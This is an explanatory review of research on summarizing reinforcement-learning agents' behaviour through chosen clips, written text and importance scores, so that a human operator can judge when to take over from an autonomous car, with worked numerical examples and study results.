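To build a summary from critical states, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps of driving and kept the 1,000 most critical. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states with k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, and showed people the most critical state from each group. They measured similarity using the activity in the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network, so nobody had to design a distance measure. Each group gets one example regardless of its size, so the summary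 is more likely to include a rare situation like the left lane, provided that it makes the top 1,000 and the network represents it differently from the other lanes.

### How the measures differ

Every score marks an empty road as unimportant, but the scores can differ widely in other states. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses another variant, the best Q-value minus the second best. It takes this from *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020), which adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to agents built on deep neural networks. The table compares the scores in three invented states with three actions each. The entropy values assume a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, the kind of policy Soft Actor-Critic aims for.

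| Measure | Q-values 10, 9, 8 | Q-values 10, 9, −50 | Q-values 10, −50, −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Best minus average | 1 | 20.3 | 40 |
| Best minus second best | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Entropy (low means critical) | 0.83 | 0.58 | about 0 |

The choice of measure matters in the middle column. On a road along a river, for example, the car can always steer into the water, which would be a disaster, but its other two actions are both fine and no half-competent agent would steer into the water. The best-minus-worst score rates every second on this road as highly important, so a HIGHLIGHTS summary might consist of five clips of a car driving uneventfully beside a river. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because the agent will never consider the worst one.

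The more actions there are, the less a single terrible one affects the average. Huang and colleagues divided their car's steering range into 200 angles. If 199 of them have a Q-value of 10 and one has −50, the best-minus-average score is only 0.3, while the best-minus-worst score is 60.

The best-minus-second-best score identifies states in which only one action is good enough. It works for a game with four moves but fails for a car with 200 steering angles. The second-best angle is usually right next to the best one and almost as good, so the score is close to zero even when the car must swerve to avoid a crash.

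These scores measure what is at stake, which is closer to L, and none of them includes p, the probability that the agent will make an error. Each approach to a lorry gets a high score even if the car always brakes perfectly, so the summary of a good car consists of dangers it handled well. The operator has to judge from the clips whether the agent does the right thing, and if it does, she learns where she can leave it alone.

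### When to take over after seeing the critical states

Huang and colleagues give an argument for why critical states should tell an operator when to take over. They assume she knows the task well and has her own view of which states are critical. She first watches the agent in the states that its policy treats as critical. If she sees it do something wrong, treat a harmless state as critical, or leave out a state that she considers critical, she can refuse to use it. If she goes ahead, each state she later encounters falls under one of three headings:

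- **She doesn't consider the state critical.** She has no reason to care what the agent does, so she leaves it running.
- **She considers the state critical, and the policy treats it as critical too.** She has watched the agent act in such states and approved, so she leaves it running.
- **She considers the state critical, but the policy doesn't treat it as critical.** She should take over immediately.

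Without the summary, a user couldn't tell the dangers the agent has learned to handle from those it hasn't. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose critical states include red lights and pedestrians on a crosswalk. A passenger who has seen these states will be ready to take control when someone crosses the road where there is no crosswalk.

The example car doesn't fit under any of the three headings. If its left-lane approaches appear among the critical states, the operator sees it speed up towards another vehicle and disapproves. The argument depends on her then refusing to use the car, although plenty of people would keep one that drives well in three lanes out of four. The sensible rule for them is to take over in the left lane, and Huang and colleagues count a takeover as correct in this situation in their own experiments.

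She also has the harder task of generalising from ten examples to all the states they stand for. She can recognise a danger that the policy doesn't treat as critical only by noticing that it is missing from the summary, but it may be missing for other reasons. A situation that comes up once in every 10,000 time steps has about a 37% chance of not occurring at all in a recording of that length. A situation may also have fallen just outside the most critical 10%, or been grouped with a slightly more critical state. If the car handles these situations well, she would take over unnecessarily. She may also generalise too far, and assume that the car will brake for a fallen tree because she saw it brake for a lorry.

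In Huang and colleagues' Pong experiment, people made both kinds of mistake. Many took over needlessly even after seeing good examples. People whose examples left out one type of critical state reported about as much trust as people who saw a complete set, though they tended to take control more often. Huang and colleagues say that part of their method's main drawback is that it relies on people generalising correctly. They suggest working out how people generalise and showing them extra states, critical or not, to correct their misunderstandings.

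### When the agent's values miss the danger

The most serious objection to all of these measures is that they rely on the agent's own estimates. A Q-value is defined in terms of the reward that will actually follow, but a trained agent can only estimate it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of explanation methods, makes this criticism of summaries in general and adds that different agents' estimates are hard to compare.

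Suppose a car has never learned that closing on a vehicle in the left lane is dangerous. In that situation, it might estimate values of 8.2 for speeding up, 8.1 for slowing down and 8.0 for changing to the right lane, when the true values are −1, −0.9 and 6. The true gap is 7, but the estimated gap is 0.2, the same as on an empty road. The car speeds up because its estimates are wrong, and HIGHLIGHTS leaves the clip out for the same reason. Many agents take the action with the highest estimated value, so they choose badly only where their estimates are wrong, which is also where an importance score based on those estimates is least reliable.

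The car in Menkes and colleagues' experiment would be an easier case, because its fault comes from a hidden switch between two policies. The well-trained policy presumably has sensible estimates for the left lane too. A summary based on those estimates would give a high score to the car's approach to the vehicle ahead, so the clip would show the other policy driving towards it.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of how often an agent's Q-values or action probabilities fail to reveal its errors. They recorded two agents playing Beamrider, a shooting game, and examined the moment just before each death. For one agent, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. For the other, they measured the gap between the log probabilities of the most and least likely actions. The gap just before death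 was in the top 5% of all gaps for 22% of the first agent's deaths and 47% of the second's, compared with about 5% if the gap were unrelated to danger.

So the scores carry information about danger even when the agent is about to make a fatal mistake. Grushin and colleagues suggest this is because an agent learns each estimate from many similar situations. If the choice of action mattered in most of them, the gap will be large even when the agent gets this one wrong. But most deaths fell outside the top 5%, and a five-clip summary is far more selective than that.

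Amir and Amir point out in their original paper that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. If three other cars give the left-lane approach scores of 6, 7 and 8, and the car that never learned about it gives 0.2, the average is 5.3, which is probably enough to get the clip into the summary. The scores have to be on a common scale first, since one agent's rewards may be ten times as large as another's. Combining scores also won't help if all the agents trained in a simulator that lacked the danger.

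### Measuring importance by experiment

Another approach is to ignore the agent's estimates and simulate what happens when it acts differently. Grushin and colleagues define the *true criticality* of a moment as the average reward lost if the agent takes n random actions and then returns to its policy. To measure it, they save the simulator's state, replay the game from there many times with different random actions, and compare the results with the original run. True criticality is in units of reward, so it is easier to interpret than a gap between estimates.

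They also use it to calculate a *safety margin*, the number of random actions an agent can probably take without losing more than a tolerable amount of reward. Repeated simulation is too slow for live use, so they learn from past runs how the quick gap score relates to true criticality, then use the quick score to estimate the margin. In Beamrider, with a tolerance of 1 unit of reward, the second agent's margin averaged about 9 actions and fell to about 2.5 just before the agent was destroyed.

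True criticality compares the agent's own behaviour with random behaviour, so it is low when the agent is doing badly. In the left lane, speeding up is worth −1, while a random choice among the three actions is worth about 1.4 on average. The true criticality is therefore about −2.4, and a search for the highest values would miss this state. Grushin and colleagues treat this as a limitation of their definition. But an operator looking for errors could use the negative values, because they mark states in which the agent drives worse than it would by acting at random.

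*RICE* (2024) describes a related method called StateMask. It trains a second neural network to choose, at each step, whether to let the agent act or to replace its action with a random one. The training goal is to keep the final reward as close as possible to what the agent would have earned without interference. The important steps are those the network must leave alone. Because the goal is to avoid any change in the reward, up or down, a state in which random actions would improve the result, such as the left lane, should count as important too.

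Both methods need a simulator whose reward reflects the harm. If the car passes through the simulated lorry, replaying will never reveal the danger.

### Rare, uncertain and unfavourable situations

Importance is only one reason to show someone a moment. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select clips by several other criteria, using records that an agent can easily keep while it learns:

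- **Frequency** is the number of times the agent has visited a state. Frequent states show its typical behaviour, and rare ones may be states that it hasn't explored enough.
- **Certainty** depends on how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the actions in a state. The measure is the entropy from earlier, divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1.
- **Favourable and unfavourable situations** are local peaks and dips in value. In a dip, no state that the agent has seen follow the current one has a lower value, so almost any change would be welcome.
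- **Sequences** show the most likely route from a dip to a peak, such as a car getting out from behind a lorry and onto a clear road.

When several states qualify, a diversity rule keeps the set of clips that maximizes the product of the largest and smallest distances between any two clips.

Choosing moments by how rarely a situation occurs doesn't use Q-values, so it can pick out the left lane even if the car's estimates there are badly wrong. The car spends only one minute in twenty in that lane, which may be why it never learned to drive there properly. But many rare situations are harmless.

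The certainty criterion complements that of Huang and colleagues, who chose clips for their driving summaries by Q-values, so each clip shows a state where the agent rates its best action far above the average. Sequeira and Gervasio also show states where the agent has spread its choices evenly, and suggest that it may need to ask for help or train more in these states. An operator who sees the car hesitating between three actions as it closes on a lorry can see directly that the policy may not treat this state as critical. With Huang and colleagues' summary, she would have to infer this from the state's absence.

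Selecting moments by several criteria seems safer than using any single one. In Sequeira and Gervasio's user study, people who saw only an agent's good moments or only its bad ones could form wrong expectations about its performance.

### Showing where two policies disagree

Amitai and Amir's method, DISAGREEMENTS, compares two agents, such as two self-driving cars on the market, to help people choose between them. Separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries are often unhelpful for this, because two competent agents tend to give high scores to the same states and do the same thing in them. The clips then look alike even if the agents behave differently everywhere else.

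DISAGREEMENTS runs one agent, the Leader, in a simulator and checks in each state which action a second agent, the Disagreer, would take. When the actions differ, the Disagreer controls the simulation for h steps while DISAGREEMENTS records what happens. The simulation is then reset to the point of disagreement, and the Leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

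This produces far too many disagreements to show, so the algorithm ranks them by how different the outcomes are:

importance = | V(s_L) − V(s_D) |

Here s_L is the state the Leader reaches h steps after the disagreement, and s_D is the state the Disagreer reaches. V is the sum of the two agents' valuations of a state, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Amitai and Amir compare the end states because agents can disagree sharply about an action that makes no lasting difference. If one car passes a van on the left and the other on the right, both may be in the same position a few seconds later, in which case the disagreement's importance is close to zero.

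Now suppose the car that never learned about the left lane is the Leader, and a better car is the Disagreer. The Leader speeds up, and after ten steps it is right behind the lorry. It still rates its position at 0.8, but the better car rates it at 0.1, for a total of 0.9. The better car moves right instead and reaches a clear stretch of road, which the two cars rate at 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 1.7. The importance is the difference, 0.8 out of a possible 2, so the clip has a good chance of being in the summary even though the faulty car's values show no danger.

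Amitai and Amir tested the method in two experiments, with five clips per summary. In the first, 74 people compared three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Each participant saw either DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS summaries and was asked to pick the better agent in each of the three possible pairs. The DISAGREEMENTS group did better on every pair. The difference was very clear for the two pairs that included the best agent (p < 0.0001 for each) and smaller but still significant for the two weaker agents (p = 0.018). The HIGHLIGHTS group often misjudged the best agent, apparently because its frog looked indecisive in one clip, hopping back and forth between logs.

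The second experiment was less convincing. In the highway simulator that Menkes and colleagues later used, 45 people compared cars trained with different preferences, such as keeping their distance or driving fast in the right-hand lane, and said which car showed more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS led to significantly better answers for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, answers were worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). The method did not make people more confident or satisfied in either experiment.

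The first result is good evidence that contrast helps people see which agent is better. But nobody in these experiments had to take over, and an operator usually supervises one car rather than choosing between agents.

### Comparing the agent with its operator

For takeover decisions, the most relevant second policy is the operator's own. She needs to see the states in which she would act differently from the car and do better by enough to justify taking over. In the earlier notation, the best clips would show states where Takeover(s) − Continue(s) is large. DISAGREEMENTS already resembles a takeover, since it hands control to the other policy for h steps. Menkes and colleagues include the human's policy in their problem definition, but none of their three proposed scores for choosing a summary uses it.

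The main obstacle is that the algorithm needs to know what she would do in every simulated state. Ten simulations of 1,000 steps each would mean asking her 10,000 questions and having her drive for h steps after every disagreement. A program could learn to imitate her from recordings of her driving, but the recordings would contain few examples of the rare dangers that matter most. Huber and colleagues raise a similar doubt about methods that produce plans people can easily understand. These methods require a model of how people plan, and it may not always be possible to get one.

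The algorithm also has to estimate which outcome she would prefer. DISAGREEMENTS uses both agents' Q-values for this, but a person has none. The simulator's reward can replace them if it matches her priorities. If it doesn't, the method of Tennenholtz and colleagues is one way to estimate her priorities, because it infers an observer's hidden costs from when she stops the agent. But this would require her to supervise the car and stop it many times before she gets the summary, which is meant to prepare her for supervising it.

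People are also less consistent than the agents in Amitai and Amir's experiments, which always took the same action in the same state. The operator might brake in time on nine occasions and too late on the tenth. A fair comparison would replay each disagreement several times and average the results, including the takeovers she gets wrong.

It would take less work to use one well-trained driving policy as a stand-in for every competent operator. The policy would choose a different action from the example car nearly every time the car closed on someone in the left lane, and simulations would show that the difference affects the outcome. It wouldn't capture the differences between a confident driver and one who makes mistakes in a tenth of her takeovers. But because it would only have to drive in a simulator, it could use the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, which a real car's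 sensors can't supply.

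## Choosing examples that let the operator predict the agent

Importance scores identify the moments when a lot is at stake. Other methods choose clips that help the operator predict the agent's actions in situations the clips don't show. Researchers call such prediction *reconstruction*, because the viewer rebuilds the agent's policy from a handful of examples. An operator who can do this after seeing the car speed up behind a lorry in the left lane can predict that it will also speed up behind a bus there.

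Selecting clips then becomes a teaching problem. A teacher who knows the right answer, and has some idea of how the pupil thinks, looks for the examples that will bring the pupil closest to it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, express this as

maximize ρ( π̂(T, M), π ) over all sets T of k examples

Each example in T consists of a state and the action the agent took in it. The agent's real policy is π. M is a model of the learner, a program that stands in for the viewer and turns the examples into a complete policy π̂. The function ρ measures how similar π and π̂ are. The simplest choice for ρ is the share of unseen states in which the learner correctly predicts the agent's action.

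Researchers can record as much of the agent's behaviour as they like, so the hard part is M, which has to resemble a person.

### Two models of the learner

Lage and colleagues compare a learner that infers the agent's goals with one that copies its actions.

Inferring goals from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds a policy for a given reward, by looking for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. The learner then works out what an agent with that reward would do in a new situation.

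Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, give the example of a delivery robot that dislikes mud. If it takes two extra steps to avoid a muddy square, a viewer can infer that mud costs it at least as much as two steps. If it later goes through mud to avoid a four-step detour, mud can't cost more than four. Each demonstration rules out some of the possible rewards, according to the inequality

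w · (μ_chosen − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

Here μ lists how much mud and how many steps each route involves, and w lists what the robot gains or loses from mud and from steps. To choose a summary for this learner, Lage and colleagues used an algorithm that finds all the inequalities implied by the agent's full policy, then picks trajectories that together cover every inequality. They filled any remaining space in the summary with random trajectories.

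The other learner uses *imitation learning*. It predicts that the agent will act as it did in similar states, without considering the agent's goal. Lage and colleagues represent the states as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and spread the known actions along the links to states whose actions are unknown. They build the summary one example at a time, each time adding the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in the other states.

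The example car is difficult for the learner that infers goals, because this learner assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goals. It has to find a reward that explains why the car brakes in three lanes but accelerates towards a lorry in the left one. It can do this if its features include the lane, perhaps by inferring a reward that puts speed above safety in the left lane. Without that feature, it may find no reward that fits. The imitation learner predicts that the car will speed up in the left lane again because it did so in the examples. But it has little basis for predicting what the car will do in a situation unlike any of the examples, such as roadworks, where knowing the agent's goals would help.

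### What a wrong guess about the learner costs

Lage and colleagues first tested the two learners in simulation on three tasks. In a *gridworld*, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 board of coloured squares, and each colour is worth a fixed number of points between −100 and 100. In a small Pac-Man game, the agent must reach one food pellet without meeting a ghost. In an HIV simulator, the agent reads six measurements from a patient and decides which of two drugs to give, if any. The summaries contained 12 examples for Pac-Man and 24 for each of the other two tasks.

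When each learner had a summary chosen for it, the imitation learner predicted more actions correctly in the HIV and Pac-Man tasks, and the goal-inferring learner did better in the gridworld. Giving a learner the other's summary usually made its predictions much worse. In Pac-Man, though, the goal-inferring learner did about as well with the imitation learner's summary as with its own.

They then gave the gridworld and HIV tasks to 147 people recruited online. Each person studied one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new situations. The HIV version disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge would not help. This table shows the share of correct predictions by people and by the two programs in the same nine situations. Guessing would score 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the gridworld.

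| Task | Examples chosen for | Imitation program | Goal-inferring program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | Goal inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gridworld | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Gridworld | Goal inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The contrast between the programs is stark partly because Lage and colleagues picked summaries and test situations that showed it clearly. Across all the unseen states in the HIV task, the imitation program scored 0.89 with its own summary and 0.76 with the other, a much smaller loss. But in the gridworld, the goal-inferring program still fell from 0.91 to 0.20, which is no better than guessing.

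When asked how they had made their predictions in the HIV task, 78% of participants described a form of imitation, comparing the new patient with similar ones in the summary. Only one person described inferring a goal. Participants were significantly more accurate with the summary chosen for imitation (p < 0.001), but the difference of 0.12 is about one more correct answer out of nine.

In the gridworld, the choice of summary made no significant difference (p = 0.24). When people explained how they made their predictions, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who described inferring a goal scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.27 for those who described imitation. The groups were small (20 and 11 people), and more attentive participants may have been more likely both to look for a goal and to score well. Some people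 also used information that neither program had. They thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it went by colour alone.

A wrong model of the learner can make a summary useless to a program, but the error mattered less for people, who seem to mix methods. People were also much less accurate than a program given the right summary, and choosing between these two models won't make them as accurate.

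A model can also describe correctly how people learn but overestimate how precisely they do it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, taught people the goals of a simulated car that had to balance keeping its distance against making progress. For a learner who makes perfect inferences, their algorithm chose a single example, because every wrong goal would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. People can't see such slight differences. The most successful model assumed that viewers reject a possible goal only if it would have led to a visibly different path. People taught with this model were significantly better at predicting the car's path in new situations than those who saw the single example (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models hardly improved on the one that assumed perfect inference.

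In the same study, the car sometimes merged in front of another vehicle and sometimes behind it. People who had seen only one of these manoeuvres predicted the other less well than people who had seen neither, apparently because they assumed the car always did what they had watched. When Huang and colleagues added examples so that every manoeuvre appeared, their best model beat a random selection, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). A summary of the example car should therefore pair the clip of it speeding up behind a lorry in the left lane with one of it handling a lorry properly in another lane, because an operator who sees only the first clip may expect the car to speed up everywhere.

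### When nobody knows how the viewer learns

One response is to look for a summary that works for several kinds of learner. In earlier simulations, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that some summaries in the Pac-Man and HIV tasks still worked fairly well for the learner they weren't designed for, but none did in the gridworld.

Another approach starts from what the viewer already believes. In a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein represent the viewer's belief as a probability for each possible reward. Their algorithm picks demonstrations from the parts of the task that will do most to correct this belief. A driver who already expects the car to brake for pedestrians doesn't need a clip of it, so the summary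 can show how the car behaves in the left lane instead.

Lee and colleagues test the viewer after a few demonstrations by having her predict the robot's route in a new situation. If she gets it wrong, their system shows her the right answer, updates its model of her beliefs, and chooses another demonstration aimed at the mistake. In a study of 206 people, they compared this system with a fixed set of demonstrations, keeping the typical number of demonstrations and tests the same. They measured *regret*, the reward the robot would lose by following the person's predicted route instead of the best one. Average regret was 43% lower with the full system than with the fixed set (0.24 versus 0.42), and most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks.

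The people with lower regret didn't report understanding the robot any better, so asking an operator whether she feels ready is a poor substitute for testing her. A test for the car example could be as simple as pausing a clip when the car is in the left lane and asking her what it will do next.

### The three scores of Menkes and colleagues

Menkes and colleagues apply reconstruction to takeovers. They record many of the agent's trajectories, set some aside for testing, and search the rest for the best small subset. They propose three ways to score a candidate subset.

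Two of the scores use an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn the same thing separately. The spread of their answers gives an idea of their uncertainty. One ensemble learns the agent's Q-values from all the recorded trajectories, and I write its estimates as Q. Another learns them only from the candidate summary, and its estimates are Q̂. The comparison uses s₀ and a₀, the first state and action of each test trajectory.

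The **variance ratio** is the average over the test trajectories of

Var[ Q̂(s₀, a₀) ] / Var[ Q(s₀, a₀) ]

where Var is the variance among the networks in an ensemble. A low score is good. Menkes and colleagues expect complicated situations to produce a lot of disagreement even with all the data, which makes the denominator large. A good summary should cover such situations, so that the networks trained on it agree and the numerator is small.

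The **squared error** is the average over the test trajectories of

( E[ Q(s₀, a₀) ] − E[ Q̂(s₀, a₀) ] )²

where E is the mean over the networks in an ensemble. Again, a low score is good. It means that someone who had seen only the summary would value the agent's actions about as accurately as someone who had seen everything.

The **log-likelihood** does without Q-values. A standard classification program learns from the summary to predict the agent's action from the state, and the score is the average over the test data of

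ln P(a | s)

where P(a | s) is the probability that the program gave to the action the agent really took. A high score is good, and the best possible score is 0, for a program that is always certain and always right. This is a form of imitation learning, which Menkes and colleagues think may be closer to how a person reads a summary.

Trying every subset is out of the question. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five trajectories from a thousand, and each would require training at least one new model. Menkes and colleagues use a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidates over many generations:

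1. It starts with a population of random subsets and scores them all.
2. It keeps some of the subsets with good scores.
3. It makes new subsets by mixing trajectories from two good ones. If one contains a useful left-lane clip and the other a useful clip of overtaking, their offspring may contain both.
4. It adds some entirely new random subsets, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of summary.
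5. It scores the new population and repeats the process.

The search improved all three scores over the generations, though nothing guarantees that it finds the best subset.

The two scores based on Q-values use only the start of each test trajectory. If the test drives begin on a clear road, the left lane affects the scores only through its share of the total reward expected from there. Both scores also consider only the action the agent took. A learner could match that action's value exactly without knowing that another action would have been better, which is what an operator needs to know before she takes over.

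### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

The variance ratio can be good even when the networks are wrong, because it measures only how closely their values agree. Suppose a summary contains only clips from the three good lanes. Three networks trained on it might value speeding up in the left lane at 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1, because speeding up went well in all the clips that showed it. Three networks trained on all the data might value it at −2, −1 and 0. The variance ratio for this state is 0.01, which is excellent, even though the summary omits what the operator most needs to know, that speeding up in the left lane goes badly. The squared error is 81, which does reflect the omission.

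The squared error fails when both ensembles make the same mistake. If the recordings contain no left-lane crashes, even the networks trained on everything may value speeding up at about 8, and the error is close to zero. The training method can also bias their estimates. Menkes and colleagues use deep Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. But the example car keeps speeding up, so the networks may overrate its position in the left lane.

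Statistical theory explains why agreement is weak evidence. A learning method's error has a part that varies from one training run to the next and a part common to all runs, called bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that the spread of an ensemble can reflect only the part that varies. In their example, an ensemble fits a smooth curve where the true one bends sharply. All its members are wrong in the same way there, so the estimated uncertainty stays low.

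Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found the same problem in a simulated robot that pushes a block, using three networks that predicted the next camera image. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times normal. A change in the lighting, which didn't affect how the block moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. The networks weren't using the block's response to earlier pushes, so they couldn't detect the change in the floor. These networks predict images rather than Q-values, but disagreement in an ensemble trained on driving could similarly fail to reveal a wet road.

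Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) offer a partial remedy in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They note that if an agent has never received a reward, every network in an ensemble may learn to predict zero for all states, including those the agent has never visited. They add a different fixed random function to each network's output. Training cancels out the random function where there is data, but elsewhere the networks are likely to keep disagreeing. With this change, a summary that leaves out the left lane should get a worse variance ratio. The change wouldn't help if the networks had plenty of data but all learned the same error from it.

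### Why average prediction can mislead

The log-likelihood needs no ensemble, but it has another weakness, which comes from averaging over all the test states. Suppose 95% of these states are open road and 5% are approaches to another vehicle in the left lane. A learner who has seen summary A gives the car's true action a probability of 0.95 on the open road and 0.2 in the left lane. With summary B, the figures are 0.85 and 0.9. The scores are

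A: 0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.2 = −0.129

B: 0.95 × ln 0.85 + 0.05 × ln 0.9 = −0.160

A has the higher score, so the genetic search would select it over B. But the two summaries would lead an operator to different decisions. As in the earlier example, speeding up in the left lane leads to a crash 16% of the time, and she should take over when the risk is above 5%. Suppose she knows these figures and regards the car's other actions as safe. After watching A, she thinks there is only a 20% chance the car will speed up, so she puts the risk of a crash at 3.2% (0.2 × 0.16) and leaves it running. After watching B, she thinks the chance is 90%, so she puts the risk at 14.4% (0.9 × 0.16) and takes over.

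Summary A helps her predict small changes of speed and lane better than B does on an empty road, where she would leave the car alone anyway. It scores higher only because so much of the test data is empty road. If the left lane made up more than about 7% of the states, B would score higher.

Menkes and colleagues use their open-road example to make this point against Lage and colleagues' approach, but the same objection applies to their own log-likelihood. It picked out a helpful summary in their takeover experiment, but the faulty behaviour there filled one whole lane of four and may have been common enough in the data to affect the average.

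### A score built on the takeover decision

None of the three scores includes the takeover cost c, the horizon h or the human's own policy. The same summary would therefore score highest for a professional driver and for a learner who makes a mistake in one of every ten takeovers.

A score aimed at the decision itself could use the two values from the stopping rule. For each test state, let

Gain(s) = Takeover(s) − Continue(s)

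This is what the team gains if the operator takes over in state s, and it is negative if she should leave the agent alone. A summary's score is the average gain over all test states, counting only those in which someone who had learned from the summary would take over.

With the figures above, the penalty is 100 for a crash and 5 for a takeover, so taking over gains 11 in the left lane (16 − 5) and loses 5 on the open road. After summary A, the operator never takes over, and the score is 0. After summary B, she takes over only in the left lane, and the score is 0.55 (0.05 × 11). If a summary alarmed her so much that she took over everywhere, the score would be −4.2, because the needless takeovers would lose far more than the useful ones would gain.

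The gain depends on c, h and the human's policy, so all the missing quantities now affect the result. A simulator could estimate the gain once for each state, before the search begins, by giving control to a model of the human for h steps, as DISAGREEMENTS does with a second agent.

This score would still need a model of what the viewer learns from the clips, with the difficulties that Lage and colleagues found. It would also tie the summary to one kind of operator. Someone with a lower takeover cost might need to know about minor faults that the search had ignored. A smaller change would keep the log-likelihood but multiply each state's contribution by the size of the gain or loss there. That gives −1.13 for summary A and −0.83 for summary B, which ranks them correctly.

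*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents the closest existing method. In its setting, a person can answer a question herself or let an AI system answer it. For each training question, the method compares the person's expected error with the system's to determine who should answer. It then picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces their error as a team. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

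Simulations compared examples chosen to improve the joint performance of the person and the system with examples chosen only to help the person predict the system's errors. The first kind worked better when the simulated person was more accurate than the system but relied on it too readily. This advantage depended on the algorithm having information about where the person tended to go wrong. After 30 examples, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below the ideal with that information and 13.5 points below without it. With no teaching, the gap was 16.7 points. Rough estimates of the person's error rates were good enough, so it may be practical to include the human's policy in a score for takeovers.

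Their experiment with 150 people is a weaker test, because the algorithm had no information about the participants' abilities. Each question was also a separate decision, with no penalty for taking over and no later steps to consider. On a 100-point measure of answer quality, people who had studied the examples scored 58.2, compared with 57.6 for an untaught group who had the advantage of seeing the system's answers. Only half of the taught group worked out the right lessons from the examples, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. Some of the other half noticed a real pattern but overgeneralized it, writing that the system was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians.

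## Video clips, written text and length

In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, half of the people who studied well-chosen examples failed to work out the right lesson from them. An operator watching clips of the example car also has to work out for herself whether the lorry or the lane made it speed up. Collisions are especially distracting. In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues asked people to match a summary to one of several agents. Those who had seen a crash in the summary tended to choose scenarios with crashes, even if the speed and lane changes were different.

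A written summary can state the pattern directly: "In the leftmost lane the car speeds up, no matter what is ahead of it. In the other lanes it brakes or changes lane." This covers buses as well as lorries, and the writer can add how often the car crashes in the leftmost lane, which a handful of clips can't show. But if the writer wrongly attributes the behaviour to lorries, readers learn the wrong rule and have no footage to check it against.

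### How a language model writes the summary

*From Actions to Words* presents SySLLM (Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models), which produces a text in five steps:

1. It runs the agent and logs what happens. The log covers 50 episodes for each agent in MiniGrid, a set of small puzzle worlds on a grid, and 5 much longer ones for each agent in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft.
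2. It turns every observation and action into words, using fixed rules. For the example car, an entry might read "leftmost lane, lorry 40 metres ahead, getting closer; action: go faster". Each entry also includes the reward so far.
3. It gives a language model the log, a description of the task and instructions for the summary.
4. If the log is too long for the model to read at once, it splits the log, has the model summarize each part, and then has it summarize the summaries.
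5. It asks for several candidate summaries and selects one.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives more detail on the instructions and how the summary is selected. The model receives instructions to describe recurring patterns, ways of handling obstacles, inconsistencies between episodes, and figures such as success rates. It writes ten candidate summaries, and a second model converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages the ten lists and selects the candidate whose list is fifth closest to the average. This choice is a compromise, because candidates near the average tend to make general statements, while distant ones contain more details about particular situations.

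This procedure could easily miss a rare fault. If the captions don't mention the lane, the language model can't identify it as important. And if only two of the ten candidates mention the left lane, those two are probably far from the average, so the program is unlikely to choose them. An operator would be better off with a list of every fault that any candidate mentions, after someone has checked each fault against the log.

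### How accurate the text is

*From Actions to Words* compares a language model's summaries of agents with summaries by six graduate students who had experience training such agents. The students watched a two-minute video of each agent, then wrote their summaries under the same instructions as the model. The paper splits all the summaries into single claims and calculates two scores. Recall is the share of a student's claims that also appear in the generated text, and precision is the share of the generated claims that the students accept. A partial match counts as half.

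Precision and recall both averaged 0.84 across eight agents. Recall ranged from 0.69, for an agent that has to fetch a key and open a door, to 0.93, for a Crafter agent that gathers resources. Precision ranged from 0.77, for an agent that dodges moving obstacles, to 0.93, for a Crafter agent that acts at random. The experts also differed. For the key-and-door agent, the text covered half of one expert's claims and 92% of another's.

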